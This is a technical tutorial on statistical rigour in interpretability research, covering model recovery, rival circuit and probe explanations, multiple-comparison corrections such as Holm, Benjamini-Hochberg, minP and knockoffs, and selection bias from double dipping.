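Before comparing explanations on real data, a researcher can check whether the comparison is able to tell them apart. This check is called model recovery:

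1. Write each explanation as a model that can generate data.
2. Generate many data sets from each model, of the same size as the real one.
3. Fit every model to every data set, and pick a winner by the rule planned for the real data.
4. Count how often each model wins on data from each source.

The counts form a confusion matrix. The one below is an invented illustration, with 100 data sets from each of three explanations of why a probe can read the sum of two numbers from a network's activations:

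| True source of the data | "Copies" wins | "Mixture" wins | "Computation" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network only copies the two numbers | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| The network mixes them in some generic way | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| The network computes the sum | 1 | 9 | 90 |

The comparison detects computation 90% of the time, but of the 127 times it selects computation, 37 (29%) are wrong. Nearly all of these errors come from mixtures.

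If the researcher had never thought of mixtures, the matrix would have looked much better. With only two candidates, the six copy data sets that "mixture" won would go to one of the other two, so computation would wrongly win between 2 and 8 times in 100. But if the real network was a mixture, computation would win between 35% and 95% of the time, and the researcher could not tell this from the matrix.

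The matrix therefore describes only the candidates in it, and only at the settings that generated the data. It can still expose a faulty comparison. Van Rooyen cites a study by Avitan and Golan of methods for deciding which neural network best predicts human judgements. They had each network generate simulated judgements and checked whether the same network predicted them best. With one common fitting method, it did so less than 80% of the time, even with 4.2 million training items.

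### A consciousness test moved to language models

Van Rooyen used the same idea to check whether the two-state test would work on a language model. The test comes from global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in an all-or-none event. "Conscious" here means only available for report and use, not that the system has feelings.

The planned version for language models replaces the volume of the sound with the number of clues about a concept in a text, and the brain signal with the output of a linear decoder at one layer. The study on a real language model has not yet produced confirmatory data. The audit used simulated decoder outputs so that the right answer was always known.

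The simulated data came from twelve generators in which responses varied smoothly, with 1,000 data sets from each. The pair of models inherited from the human study wrongly found two states in 989 of the 12,000. Wider families of models, which allowed for more ways in which concepts could differ, never did:

| Generator of smooth data | Wrong decisions, inherited pair | Wrong decisions, wider families |
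|---|---|---|
| Concepts differ widely in how many clues they need | 651 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Concepts differ widely in how variable the responses are | 337 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Concepts differ moderately in how variable the responses are | 1 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| The other nine | 0 of 9,000 | 0 of 9,000 |

The errors occur because the candidates did not include the correct explanation, which is that responses rise smoothly but with different thresholds for different concepts. If some concepts need two clues and others need six, then at four clues the responses are already high for the first group and still low for the second. The pooled responses therefore form two clusters, even though the response to each concept rises smoothly. The inherited graded model can't produce two clusters because it assumes that all concepts need the same number of clues. The two-state model can,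 so it fits better.

Van Rooyen warns against treating 989 in 12,000 as a general false positive rate. The error rate was 65% for one generator and zero for nine others, so the total depends mainly on which generators the audit included. The audit also carried over only the two models from the human procedure and did not rerun the whole procedure.

The error count of zero for the wider families needs similar caution. Those families contained all twelve generators, so the true explanation was always a candidate, and no data set came close to the boundary between the two decisions. Even for these generators, 0 errors in 1,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.3%. The procedure's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow for six of the twelve generators, and van Rooyen does not yet consider the procedure fit for a confirmatory study.

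A test can also avoid false positives by rarely detecting anything. The wider families detected two states in 599 of the 600 data sets that had them, although these were all easy cases. The dip test, another standard method, also had no false positives on the 12,000 smooth data sets, but it detected two states in only 18 of the 600.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

Model recovery cannot separate two explanations that make the same predictions in every experiment the researcher runs. The network that copies its input to nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1, shows how the choice of experiments matters. The table compares the network's output with the predictions of four explanations:

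| Experiment | Network | A alone | B alone | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 1, A forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 1, B forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four explanations fit the network's normal behaviour. Forcing A to 1 rules out "B alone" and "A and B", so a researcher who had considered only those two rivals would conclude that the output depends on A alone. Forcing B to 1 then rules out "A alone" and leaves only the correct explanation.

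Both one-node circuits get a perfect faithfulness score because each is scored only on the ablation whose result it predicts correctly. Scoring every rival explanation on every experiment breaks the tie.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, and recommends more varied interventions. For instance, setting A to the value it has on the other input is more informative than ablating everything outside a circuit. The paper adds that asking fewer questions doesn't solve the problem. If some explanation answers every question correctly, dropping a question can only increase the number of explanations that fit.

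The problem also occurs in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and three colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They called two explanations incompatible if they shared a goal and a way of simplifying the network but described different computations. One network had learned exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a given circuit could have several valid interpretations. When the team instead started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could implement it, they found 159 perfect matches.

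Some perfect circuits might differ only in redundant components, but many incompatible ones remained after the team selected for small size as well as faithfulness. Large language models may have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

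### Predicting a model's mistakes

Explanations that predict the same correct answers from a model may predict different wrong ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the models they are supposed to explain.

A test of the published circuit for GPT-2's name task used 26,000 sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.3% of the sentences the model got right but only 14.2% of those the model got wrong, or about 98.6% overall. A rule that always gives the correct name would agree on 99.1%, though it contains no mechanism. When a model is nearly always right, overall agreement mostly measures whether a circuit can do the task.

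To find what the circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues then searched 3,574 combinations of attention head and token position outside it and restored 63. On the same test set, which they had not used in the search, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, and its agreement with the model's correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

This improvement could also have come from adding any heads at all, or from the enlarged circuit simply giving the wrong name more often. With only two names to choose from, either change could reproduce some errors by luck. The enlarged circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, while random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41%. Shifting the original circuit's preference towards the wrong name, until it lost as many correct answers as the enlarged circuit had, reproduced 20%.

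The restored heads also led to a new prediction, that the object in the sentence should matter, which the original explanation gives no reason to expect. When the team gave the restored heads information from a sentence with "snack" in place of the original object, the enlarged circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

A circuit may also fail to reproduce a model's errors because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. The published name circuit still agreed with the model on 95% of the correct answers and 15% of the errors. But for one circuit in a Llama model that answered science questions, agreement on the correct answers dropped from 80% to 47% after matching, below the 55% for errors. In that case, the closeness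 of the decisions was enough to explain the original gap.

### Copied, mixed or computed

With probes, the rival explanations are often different reasons why information might be present. Suppose a model has to calculate *a* + *b* − *c*, and a probe can read *a* + *b* from its activations just before the answer. The model may have computed the sum as an intermediate step. But if the activations contain separate copies of *a* and *b*, a linear regression probe can do the addition itself.

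*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) reports that such copies do exist. Shalev Merin used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Each of 137 arithmetic prompts had ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference in the later activations had to come from that digit. After Shalev Merin subtracted the average of the ten versions, a probe at the last token of the prompt could identify the digit with an average accuracy of at least 79% in each of four language models, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was 12% to 27% accurate.

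An ordinary probe can therefore fail to find information that is present. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. The study proposes a separate test for each rival:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The activations hold separate copies of *a* and *b* | Train the same probe on the digits themselves | The probe does better on the activations |
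| The activations hold a generic mixture of *a* and *b* | Compare problems that add the numbers with problems that subtract them | The sum is more prominent when the problem adds, and the difference when it subtracts |
| The model computes the value but doesn't use it | Replace the value with one from another problem, leaving the copies alone | The output changes to match |

Shalev Merin checked the tests on positive controls, and the first version of the mixture test failed. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote down the intermediate value, its activations identified the pair of digits so precisely that a probe could read even random functions of the digits with at least 99% accuracy. Probe accuracy therefore could not distinguish the value the model needed from any other. A new version of the test measured how much of the variation in the activations each value explained. It passed two new controls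 and gave no false positives on 420 new simulated data sets that contained only copies and mixtures.

The test of use also worked on a positive control. To name the capital of the country where a given city is located, Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country without writing it down. Replacing the country's representation at the city's name changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the activations. At the last token, a probe could read the country with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing its representation there had no effect.

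Shalev Merin tested Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, and found signs of an unwritten *a* + *b* that neither copies nor generic mixing could explain. But the signal was weak, and it could also have been the final answer with *c* added back, which equals *a* + *b*. Replacing the signal changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement, so it remains unresolved whether the model uses the value.

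### Many circuits, one mechanism

Two explanations are rivals if they predict different results for some experiment, even one that nobody has run. For the network with nodes A and B, "the output equals the input" and "the output is A or B" are both true, and they are not rivals. The first is less detailed and makes no prediction about what happens if A is forced to 1. "The output is A alone" is a rival to "the output is A or B" because it wrongly predicts the output for some forced values of A and B.

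*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly argues that circuits with different connections can be interchangeable. It examines 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D A B C and has to predict D. The tokens varied in how common they were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also indicated that the model represents both in the same way.

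The positive control used small networks trained to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on a cue in the prompt. After ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the same tests correctly detected two mechanisms. For the copying task, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller differences between the circuits remain possible. The study also did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

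The same kinds of evidence could decide other cases. If two circuits work equally well on each other's inputs, make the same mistakes and respond alike when activations are swapped, there is little reason to call them separate mechanisms. Mahale's circuits for the name task did not meet this standard, because they succeeded on different sentences. The comparison also depends on how the researcher runs the circuits. In the Pythia study, keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits run this way can seem equally good because of connections that neither includes.

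## Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who tests every head in a network, or tries several statistics, will often get a significant result by chance. Correction procedures compensate by requiring smaller p-values. Before using one, the researcher has to decide which tests to count and which kind of error to limit.

### Which tests belong together

A family of tests includes every test that could have produced a reported finding. If a researcher tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and would have reported any significant result, the family has 144 tests, even if the paper mentions only the ten best heads.

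Suppose the researcher corrects for those ten alone and requires a p-value of at most 0.005 instead of 0.05. If no head has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 144 passes is 1 − 0.995^144, or 51%. Ten tests picked for their small p-values are much more likely to include a false positive than ten picked in advance.

A study with several claims may need several families. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, grouped their tests by the claim each one supports. They wanted to know whether a model reasons step by step internally without being asked to. Their score is positive if the model's behaviour under an ordinary prompt is closer to its behaviour when told to reason step by step than to its behaviour when told to answer directly. They computed this score for two models on four datasets with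 two software set-ups, and put these 16 tests in one family because the main claims depend on them. They put another 24 tests, which repeated part of the analysis with one measurement left out, in a second family.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 0.05 by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, *m*. Each test then has at most a 0.05/*m* chance of a false positive. These chances add up to at most 0.05, and the family-wise error rate can't exceed their sum, however the tests are related.

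Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a version that is never stricter and is sometimes more lenient:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), the next with 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare all the earlier ones significant.

Holm's threshold can relax after each rejection because, if the rejected null hypothesis was false, one fewer hypothesis is left that could be a true null. If it was true, the error has already happened. The smallest p-value is compared with the same threshold as under Bonferroni, so when Bonferroni rejects nothing, Holm rejects nothing either.

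Of the 16 main tests by Singh and colleagues, seven were significant before correction and six after Holm's procedure. The test that was no longer significant was a negative control, a set of one-step sums on which the score should have been near zero. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.46. A significant result on a negative control counts against the method, so the correction made the method look better. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result does not show that the score was zero. However, eight independent negative controls would have a 34% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, so the uncorrected result was only weak evidence against the method.

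They also point out that a correction doesn't change what is being tested, which here is variation between questions rather than between repeated answers to the same question.

### The false discovery rate

Limiting the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive, can be too strict when a study has many findings. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the expected share of false positives among the findings. If *V* of a study's *R* findings are false, the false discovery rate is the average of *V*/*R* over repetitions of the study, with *V*/*R* counted as 0 when there are no findings. This rate never exceeds the family-wise error rate, and the two are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because any finding is then false.

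To keep the rate at or below a target *q*, their procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th smallest with *i* × *q*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *i* that passes, and declare that p-value and all the smaller ones significant, including any that missed their own thresholds.

A threshold of *t* lets through at most *mt* false positives on average, so if *k* p-values pass, the share of false ones is roughly *mt*/*k* or less. The procedure uses the largest threshold at which this estimate is at most *q*.

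Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this works for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence where, roughly, a high score on one test makes high scores on the others more likely. For any other dependence, they showed that dividing *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* is enough. This makes the thresholds 2.9 times stricter for 10 tests and 5.6 times stricter for 144. The stricter thresholds may be necessary if, for example, only a fixed number of SAE features can be active at once, since one feature's activity then tends to suppress another's.

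Here are the thresholds for ten p-values, with both error rates set at 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0011 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
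| 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Findings** | **3** | **3** | **6** | **3** |

Without correction, seven of the ten tests are significant. Three remain significant under Holm's procedure, which stops at the fourth-smallest p-value because 0.009 is above the threshold of 0.0071. If that p-value had been 0.006, it would have been significant under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Six tests are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because the sixth-smallest p-value, 0.021, is below its threshold of 0.030 and no larger p-value is below its own threshold.

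The guarantee covers the list as a whole, not any particular finding on it. Suppose the researcher adds ten positive controls with tiny p-values to the family. The p-value of 0.041 is now the 17th smallest of 20, so its threshold rises to 0.0425 and the result counts as a finding, although the evidence for it has not changed. Positive controls therefore belong in a separate family.

The procedure also cannot correct for selection that has already happened. If a list contains only p-values of 0.05 or less, even the largest passes its threshold, so the procedure declares everything on the list significant. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks that make predictions from tables of data, applied it to 30 headline findings after leaving out results that were not significant, so all 30 necessarily passed. The study calls this check "a weak sieve" and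 puts more weight on its corrections within smaller families. The omission probably made no difference, because all 30 p-values were below 0.001 and would have passed even in a family of 1,500 tests.

Counting every test is more informative. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity in individual cells, reports 153 tests and classes 58 of them as descriptive. Of the other 95, 63 were significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05. If the false discovery rate was at its target, about three of those 63 findings would be false on average. The paper also lists its main negative results.

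### Testing the largest score

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections don't account for overlap between tests. Singh and colleagues recomputed their score on a set of school maths problems with each of the 63 possible combinations of six measurements. Depending on the model and software, 84% to 91% of the combinations gave a significantly positive score before correction, but only 65% to 84% did after Holm's correction. All 63 tests used the same answers from the same model, so they were far from independent.

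A permutation test on the maximum statistic adjusts for this overlap automatically. For a claim that some of 144 heads carry information about sentiment, it goes like this:

1. Score all 144 heads on the real data.
2. Shuffle the sentiment labels among the inputs, score all the heads again, and keep only the largest score.
3. Repeat this *B* times.
4. For each head, count how many of the *B* largest scores are at least as high as its real score, add 1, and divide by *B* + 1. The result is a p-value already corrected for all 144 tests.

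If the heads' scores always rise and fall together, the largest score behaves like a single head's score, and the correction barely reduces statistical power. If the scores vary independently, the correction is close to Bonferroni's.

Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, illustrate the idea with a 2008 study that tested many foods and linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy (p = 0.0034). Young and colleagues shuffled the babies' sexes, repeated all the tests, and found that at least one food had a p-value that small about 28% of the time, so the corrected p-value was 0.28.

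The same method works when the researcher chooses among several statistics. Probe accuracy and the logit gap are on different scales, so the researcher converts each to a p-value and uses the smallest p-value instead of the largest score. This version is called minP. Mandl and colleagues applied it to 48 specifications for testing whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications. In simulated data with no effect, at least one specification was significant in 70% to 76% of datasets, depending on the sample size, which is the rate that 23 to 28 independent tests would produce. The rate was 5% with minP and lower still with Bonferroni, so Bonferroni was stricter than necessary.

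A researcher who uses minP may report the best of the 48 results, because the correction accounts for choosing the best one. For the 36 specifications that behaved like eight independent tests, Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.0014, while minP would require roughly 0.006 if the overlap is similar at stricter thresholds. Simmons and colleagues objected that nobody knows how to adjust for flexible choices. Shuffling addresses part of that objection, but the researcher still has to list the choices, and the correction doesn't cover any specification left off the list.

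Researchers can also use shuffled data to test the median effect across specifications. Mandl and colleagues prefer to test the smallest p-value (minP) because a median can miss a real effect. If 99 unsuitable analyses find nothing and one suitable analysis finds a strong effect, the median is about zero. But a significant minP result shows only that at least one specification detects an effect, not that the effect is robust, so readers still need to see the other results.

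In general, the method guarantees the error rate only when every null hypothesis is true. This is enough for one claim tested in several ways, because the claim has some support if any null hypothesis is false. To name particular heads, the researcher must also assume that shuffling correctly reproduces the scores of inactive heads even when other heads are active. As with any shuffled-label null, confounds can also produce significant results. For example, if long reviews tend to be negative, a head that tracks only length can look significant.

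### How many null draws a correction needs

When a p-value comes from comparing a network with *B* randomised copies, it cannot be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, so the test needs at least 239 copies. For 144 heads, the threshold is 1/2,880 and the test needs at least 2,879 copies. With fewer copies, no layer or head can pass, however strong the effect. The 100 random networks in the probing tests on BERT would be too few for any layer to pass a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers.

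With the minimum of 239 draws, a layer passes only if it beats every random network. A layer whose true p-value is 0.001, well below the threshold, would fail 21% of the time. With 2,399 draws, a layer can pass even if up to nine random networks match or beat it, so the same layer would almost always pass.

The other procedures can work with fewer draws. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, if ten of the 144 heads beat every draw, all ten need only meet the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value, which takes 287 draws. The maximum statistic makes one comparison per draw for the whole family, so in principle 19 draws are enough for a corrected p-value of 0.05, regardless of the number of heads.

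### Knockoffs for SAE features

Knockoffs are another way to control the false discovery rate. They are synthetic copies of features that keep the correlations among the originals but carry no further information about the outcome. A feature counts as a finding if it is clearly more useful than its copy for predicting the outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, posted in November 2025, used this method to look for SAE features of Pythia-70M that predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive.

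The SAE had 32,768 features at the layer in question. The study kept the 512 with the highest average activity over 4,096 sentences and made a knockoff of each. It then fitted one logistic regression to all 1,024 columns. Each feature's score, *W*, was the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. If a feature carries no information of its own, *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many of those at or above *t* are false. The procedure chooses the smallest *t* for which

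(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

With a target rate of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the study selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The study generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same means and approximately the same covariances as the features. This construction assumes normality, contrary to the claim in the study's introduction that the method does not. SAE features are usually zero and, in most SAEs, never negative. The feature with the third-highest score was zero on 95% of inputs, but a normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero.

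This mismatch could produce false positives. Suppose feature A affects the label nonlinearly, and feature B has no effect of its own but tends to be active in the same sentences. B can then help the regression capture the part of A's effect that it would otherwise miss. B's knockoff shares only B's linear correlation with A, so it helps less, and B gets a positive score. The study did not measure how often this happens. It could have done so by running the procedure on real SAE activations with artificial labels that depend on a known set of features.

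Some of its other conclusions are too strong even if the assumptions hold. It suggests researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% target limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, and the share in a single list can be higher. It also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, although the method can easily miss a real feature. Knockoffs are generated randomly, and the study used one seed, so another seed might produce a somewhat different list.

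As further evidence, the study reports that the average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected scores, and says a ratio of 2 to 3 usually marks a meaningful difference. But it selected the features for their high scores, and taking the top quarter of random, normally distributed scores would give a ratio of about 2.

### Predictive features and mechanisms

Even a valid selection would not show that the 129 features are part of a mechanism, because the labels came from people's judgements of the reviews, not from Pythia's behaviour. A feature could help predict the labels without affecting the model's output, just as a probe could read sentiment from a BERT with random weights. The study acknowledges that its associations need not be causal.

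The method can also miss features that matter, because it tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If two features carry the same information and the model uses both, neither adds information beyond the other, so both null hypotheses are true. The backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that such redundancy can be important.

Replacing the human labels with the model's own output does not solve the problem. Burns, Thomason and Tansey explained why in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2020), first posted in 2019, which treated interpretation as a multiple testing problem well before the SAE study. A network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so changing any input will almost always change the output at least slightly. The null hypothesis that an input adds no information is therefore false for practically every input, whether or not that input matters.

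Burns and colleagues tested whether a feature's effect on a model's output is surprisingly large. They replaced part of an input, such as one region of an image, with plausible alternatives and compared the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across the regions. They also proposed a faster method that needs only one replacement per region and uses the selection rule from knockoffs, but its guarantee requires independence.

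In a photograph of two impala, the popular explanation method LIME selected only the animal on the left, and the faster method selected only the one on the right. Replacing the left impala lowered the model's probability for "impala" from 0.904 to 0.898, while replacing the right one lowered it to 0.307.

A similar experiment on SAE features would ablate each of the 129, measure how much the model's own predictions change, compare that change with the effect of ablating matched random features, and correct for 129 tests.

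### The case against routine correction

The main objection to correction is that it reduces power. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level has about 50% after a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests, and about 22% after one for 144. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a drug trial with 18 outcomes, in which the researchers reported six p-values below 0.05 as significant without correction. Two would have stayed significant under Bonferroni, and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that the loss of power had led many practitioners to ignore multiple testing altogether.

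This objection is weaker in interpretability, where data are often easy to generate. The sample needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Restoring 80% power after a Bonferroni correction takes about 2.5 times as many independent inputs for 144 tests, and about four times as many for 32,768. If the claim is about English in general, though, more sentences from the same few templates would not count as independent inputs.

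The objection that families are arbitrary is harder to answer. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a trial of two treatments for heart attacks in which the p-value for a difference in deaths was 0.0095. They sorted the trial's comparisons into four families and put deaths with 14 other outcomes after treatment. In that family, the difference in deaths passes the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.0133 but fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. If the family had also included the trial's 11 comparisons of the patients before treatment, and none of those had a small p-value, the difference would have failed both. If deaths had been the only planned outcome, the difference would have needed no correction.

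Researchers can limit this freedom by defining the family from the claim before they see the results, and by publishing every p-value so that readers can try other groupings. The choice of families matters less for the false discovery rate than for the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the false discovery rate separately in several families also controls it overall, provided that the families are large and contain some real effects. Controlling the family-wise error rate in each family does not control it overall, since ten independent families, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, together have a 40% chance of at least one.

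The claim can also determine which error rate to control. If a paper concludes that one particular head copies names, a single false positive can make that conclusion wrong, so the family-wise error rate is appropriate. A claim that a circuit consists mainly of 26 particular heads can still hold if one of them is wrong, so controlling the false discovery rate is enough. Benjamini and Hochberg made the same argument about medical treatments, where the conclusion that a treatment is better overall may hold even if one of its apparent benefits is false.

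Lenient correction is easiest to justify in exploratory work, where missing a real effect may be worse than following a false lead. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of how edits to prompts affect performance, therefore uses Benjamini-Hochberg within each family of tests and describes it as widely used in exploratory analyses. Some correction is usually still worthwhile, because testing 32,768 SAE features at 0.05 would produce about 1,600 false leads to check if none of the features mattered.

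If the researcher then tests the leads on new data, only those tests need the strict correction. With 20 leads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, compared with 0.0000015 for the whole dictionary.

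## Selecting components and testing them on held-out data

When a researcher searches a network for the components that matter most to a task, the selected components' scores are too high on average, because noise that raises a component's score also makes it more likely to be selected. This happens even if the researcher corrects for multiple tests. The researcher can remove this bias by measuring the selected components again on held-out data that wasn't used to choose them or any other part of the analysis.

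### Circular analysis

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affects a task. A researcher computes a z-score for each head, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The z-score of a head picked in advance is zero on average. If the scores are independent, the largest of the 144 is about 2.6 on average, and the mean of the top five is about 2.2. If the researcher picks the top five heads and reports their effect from the same data, they will seem to have found a real effect.

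In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) defined double dipping as using the same data for selection and analysis when the analysis is not independent of the selection. They found it in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and could not rule it out in another 20. The distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so they did not conclude that those papers were wrong.

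One of their demonstrations applies directly to probes. People in a scanner looked at objects and judged either whether each was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team tried to decode both the kind of object and the kind of judgement from brain activity. They used all the data to choose voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a classifier on odd-numbered runs and tested it on even-numbered ones. Accuracy was above 90% for both, but it was just as high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the judgement. A researcher makes the same mistake by using every prompt to pick the best layer or SAE features before splitting the prompts into training and test sets.

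Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent selection bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. They found the region by comparing A with D, holding the family-wise error rate at 5%, and then compared A with B inside it. This second comparison was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true responses were equal. The search located the right region but included some voxels at its edge because noise had raised their response to A.

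In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) looked for the source of implausibly high correlations between brain activity and personality. The highest correlation one should expect between two imperfect measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With plausible reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, that is about 0.75, but many published correlations were higher. In 28 of the 53 articles covered by survey responses, researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. In a study of ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at 0.01, so every voxel selected at that threshold will have a correlation at least that high, even if the data are pure noise.

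Double dipping can also create a false contrast. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in another region correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so random data could have given the same pattern. Similarly, five irrelevant heads chosen for their effect on a copying task will have an average z-score of 2.2 for copying and zero for arithmetic, so they will look specialized for copying.

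*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) replied that searching the whole brain for significant correlations is a valid single-step test, and that the later plots only describe its result. It also estimated the average inflation at only 0.12. The first argument supports the existence of the correlations but not their size. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds.

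Selection inflates estimates of real effects more when the sample is small. If a head's true effect equals one standard error and the threshold for significance is 1.96, the results that pass will average about 2.5 standard errors, so a published estimate will typically be about two and a half times the true effect. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, which gives 80% power, the results that pass average 3.15, only about 12% too large. Researchers who can run thousands of independent prompts should therefore see much less inflation of real effects than those who scan ten people. More prompts do not lower the top z-score among heads that do nothing, although 2.6 standard errors then corresponds to a smaller change in the output.

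Selecting inputs can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of sorting neurons by their activity before a treatment and then finding that the quiet ones seem to become more active. Similarly, suppose a model samples its answers and has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. A researcher keeps the 50 or so questions it got wrong, ablates a head that does nothing, and asks those questions again. The model now gets about 25 right, so the ablation seems to have fixed half the errors. Asking the same questions again without the ablation would show about the same improvement.

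### Select, freeze, test

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data by the unit that varies independently, such as the template, topic or entity.
2. Use one part to make every choice, including the components, layer, metric and threshold.
3. Freeze those choices.
4. Run the analysis once on the other part and report the result, whatever it is.

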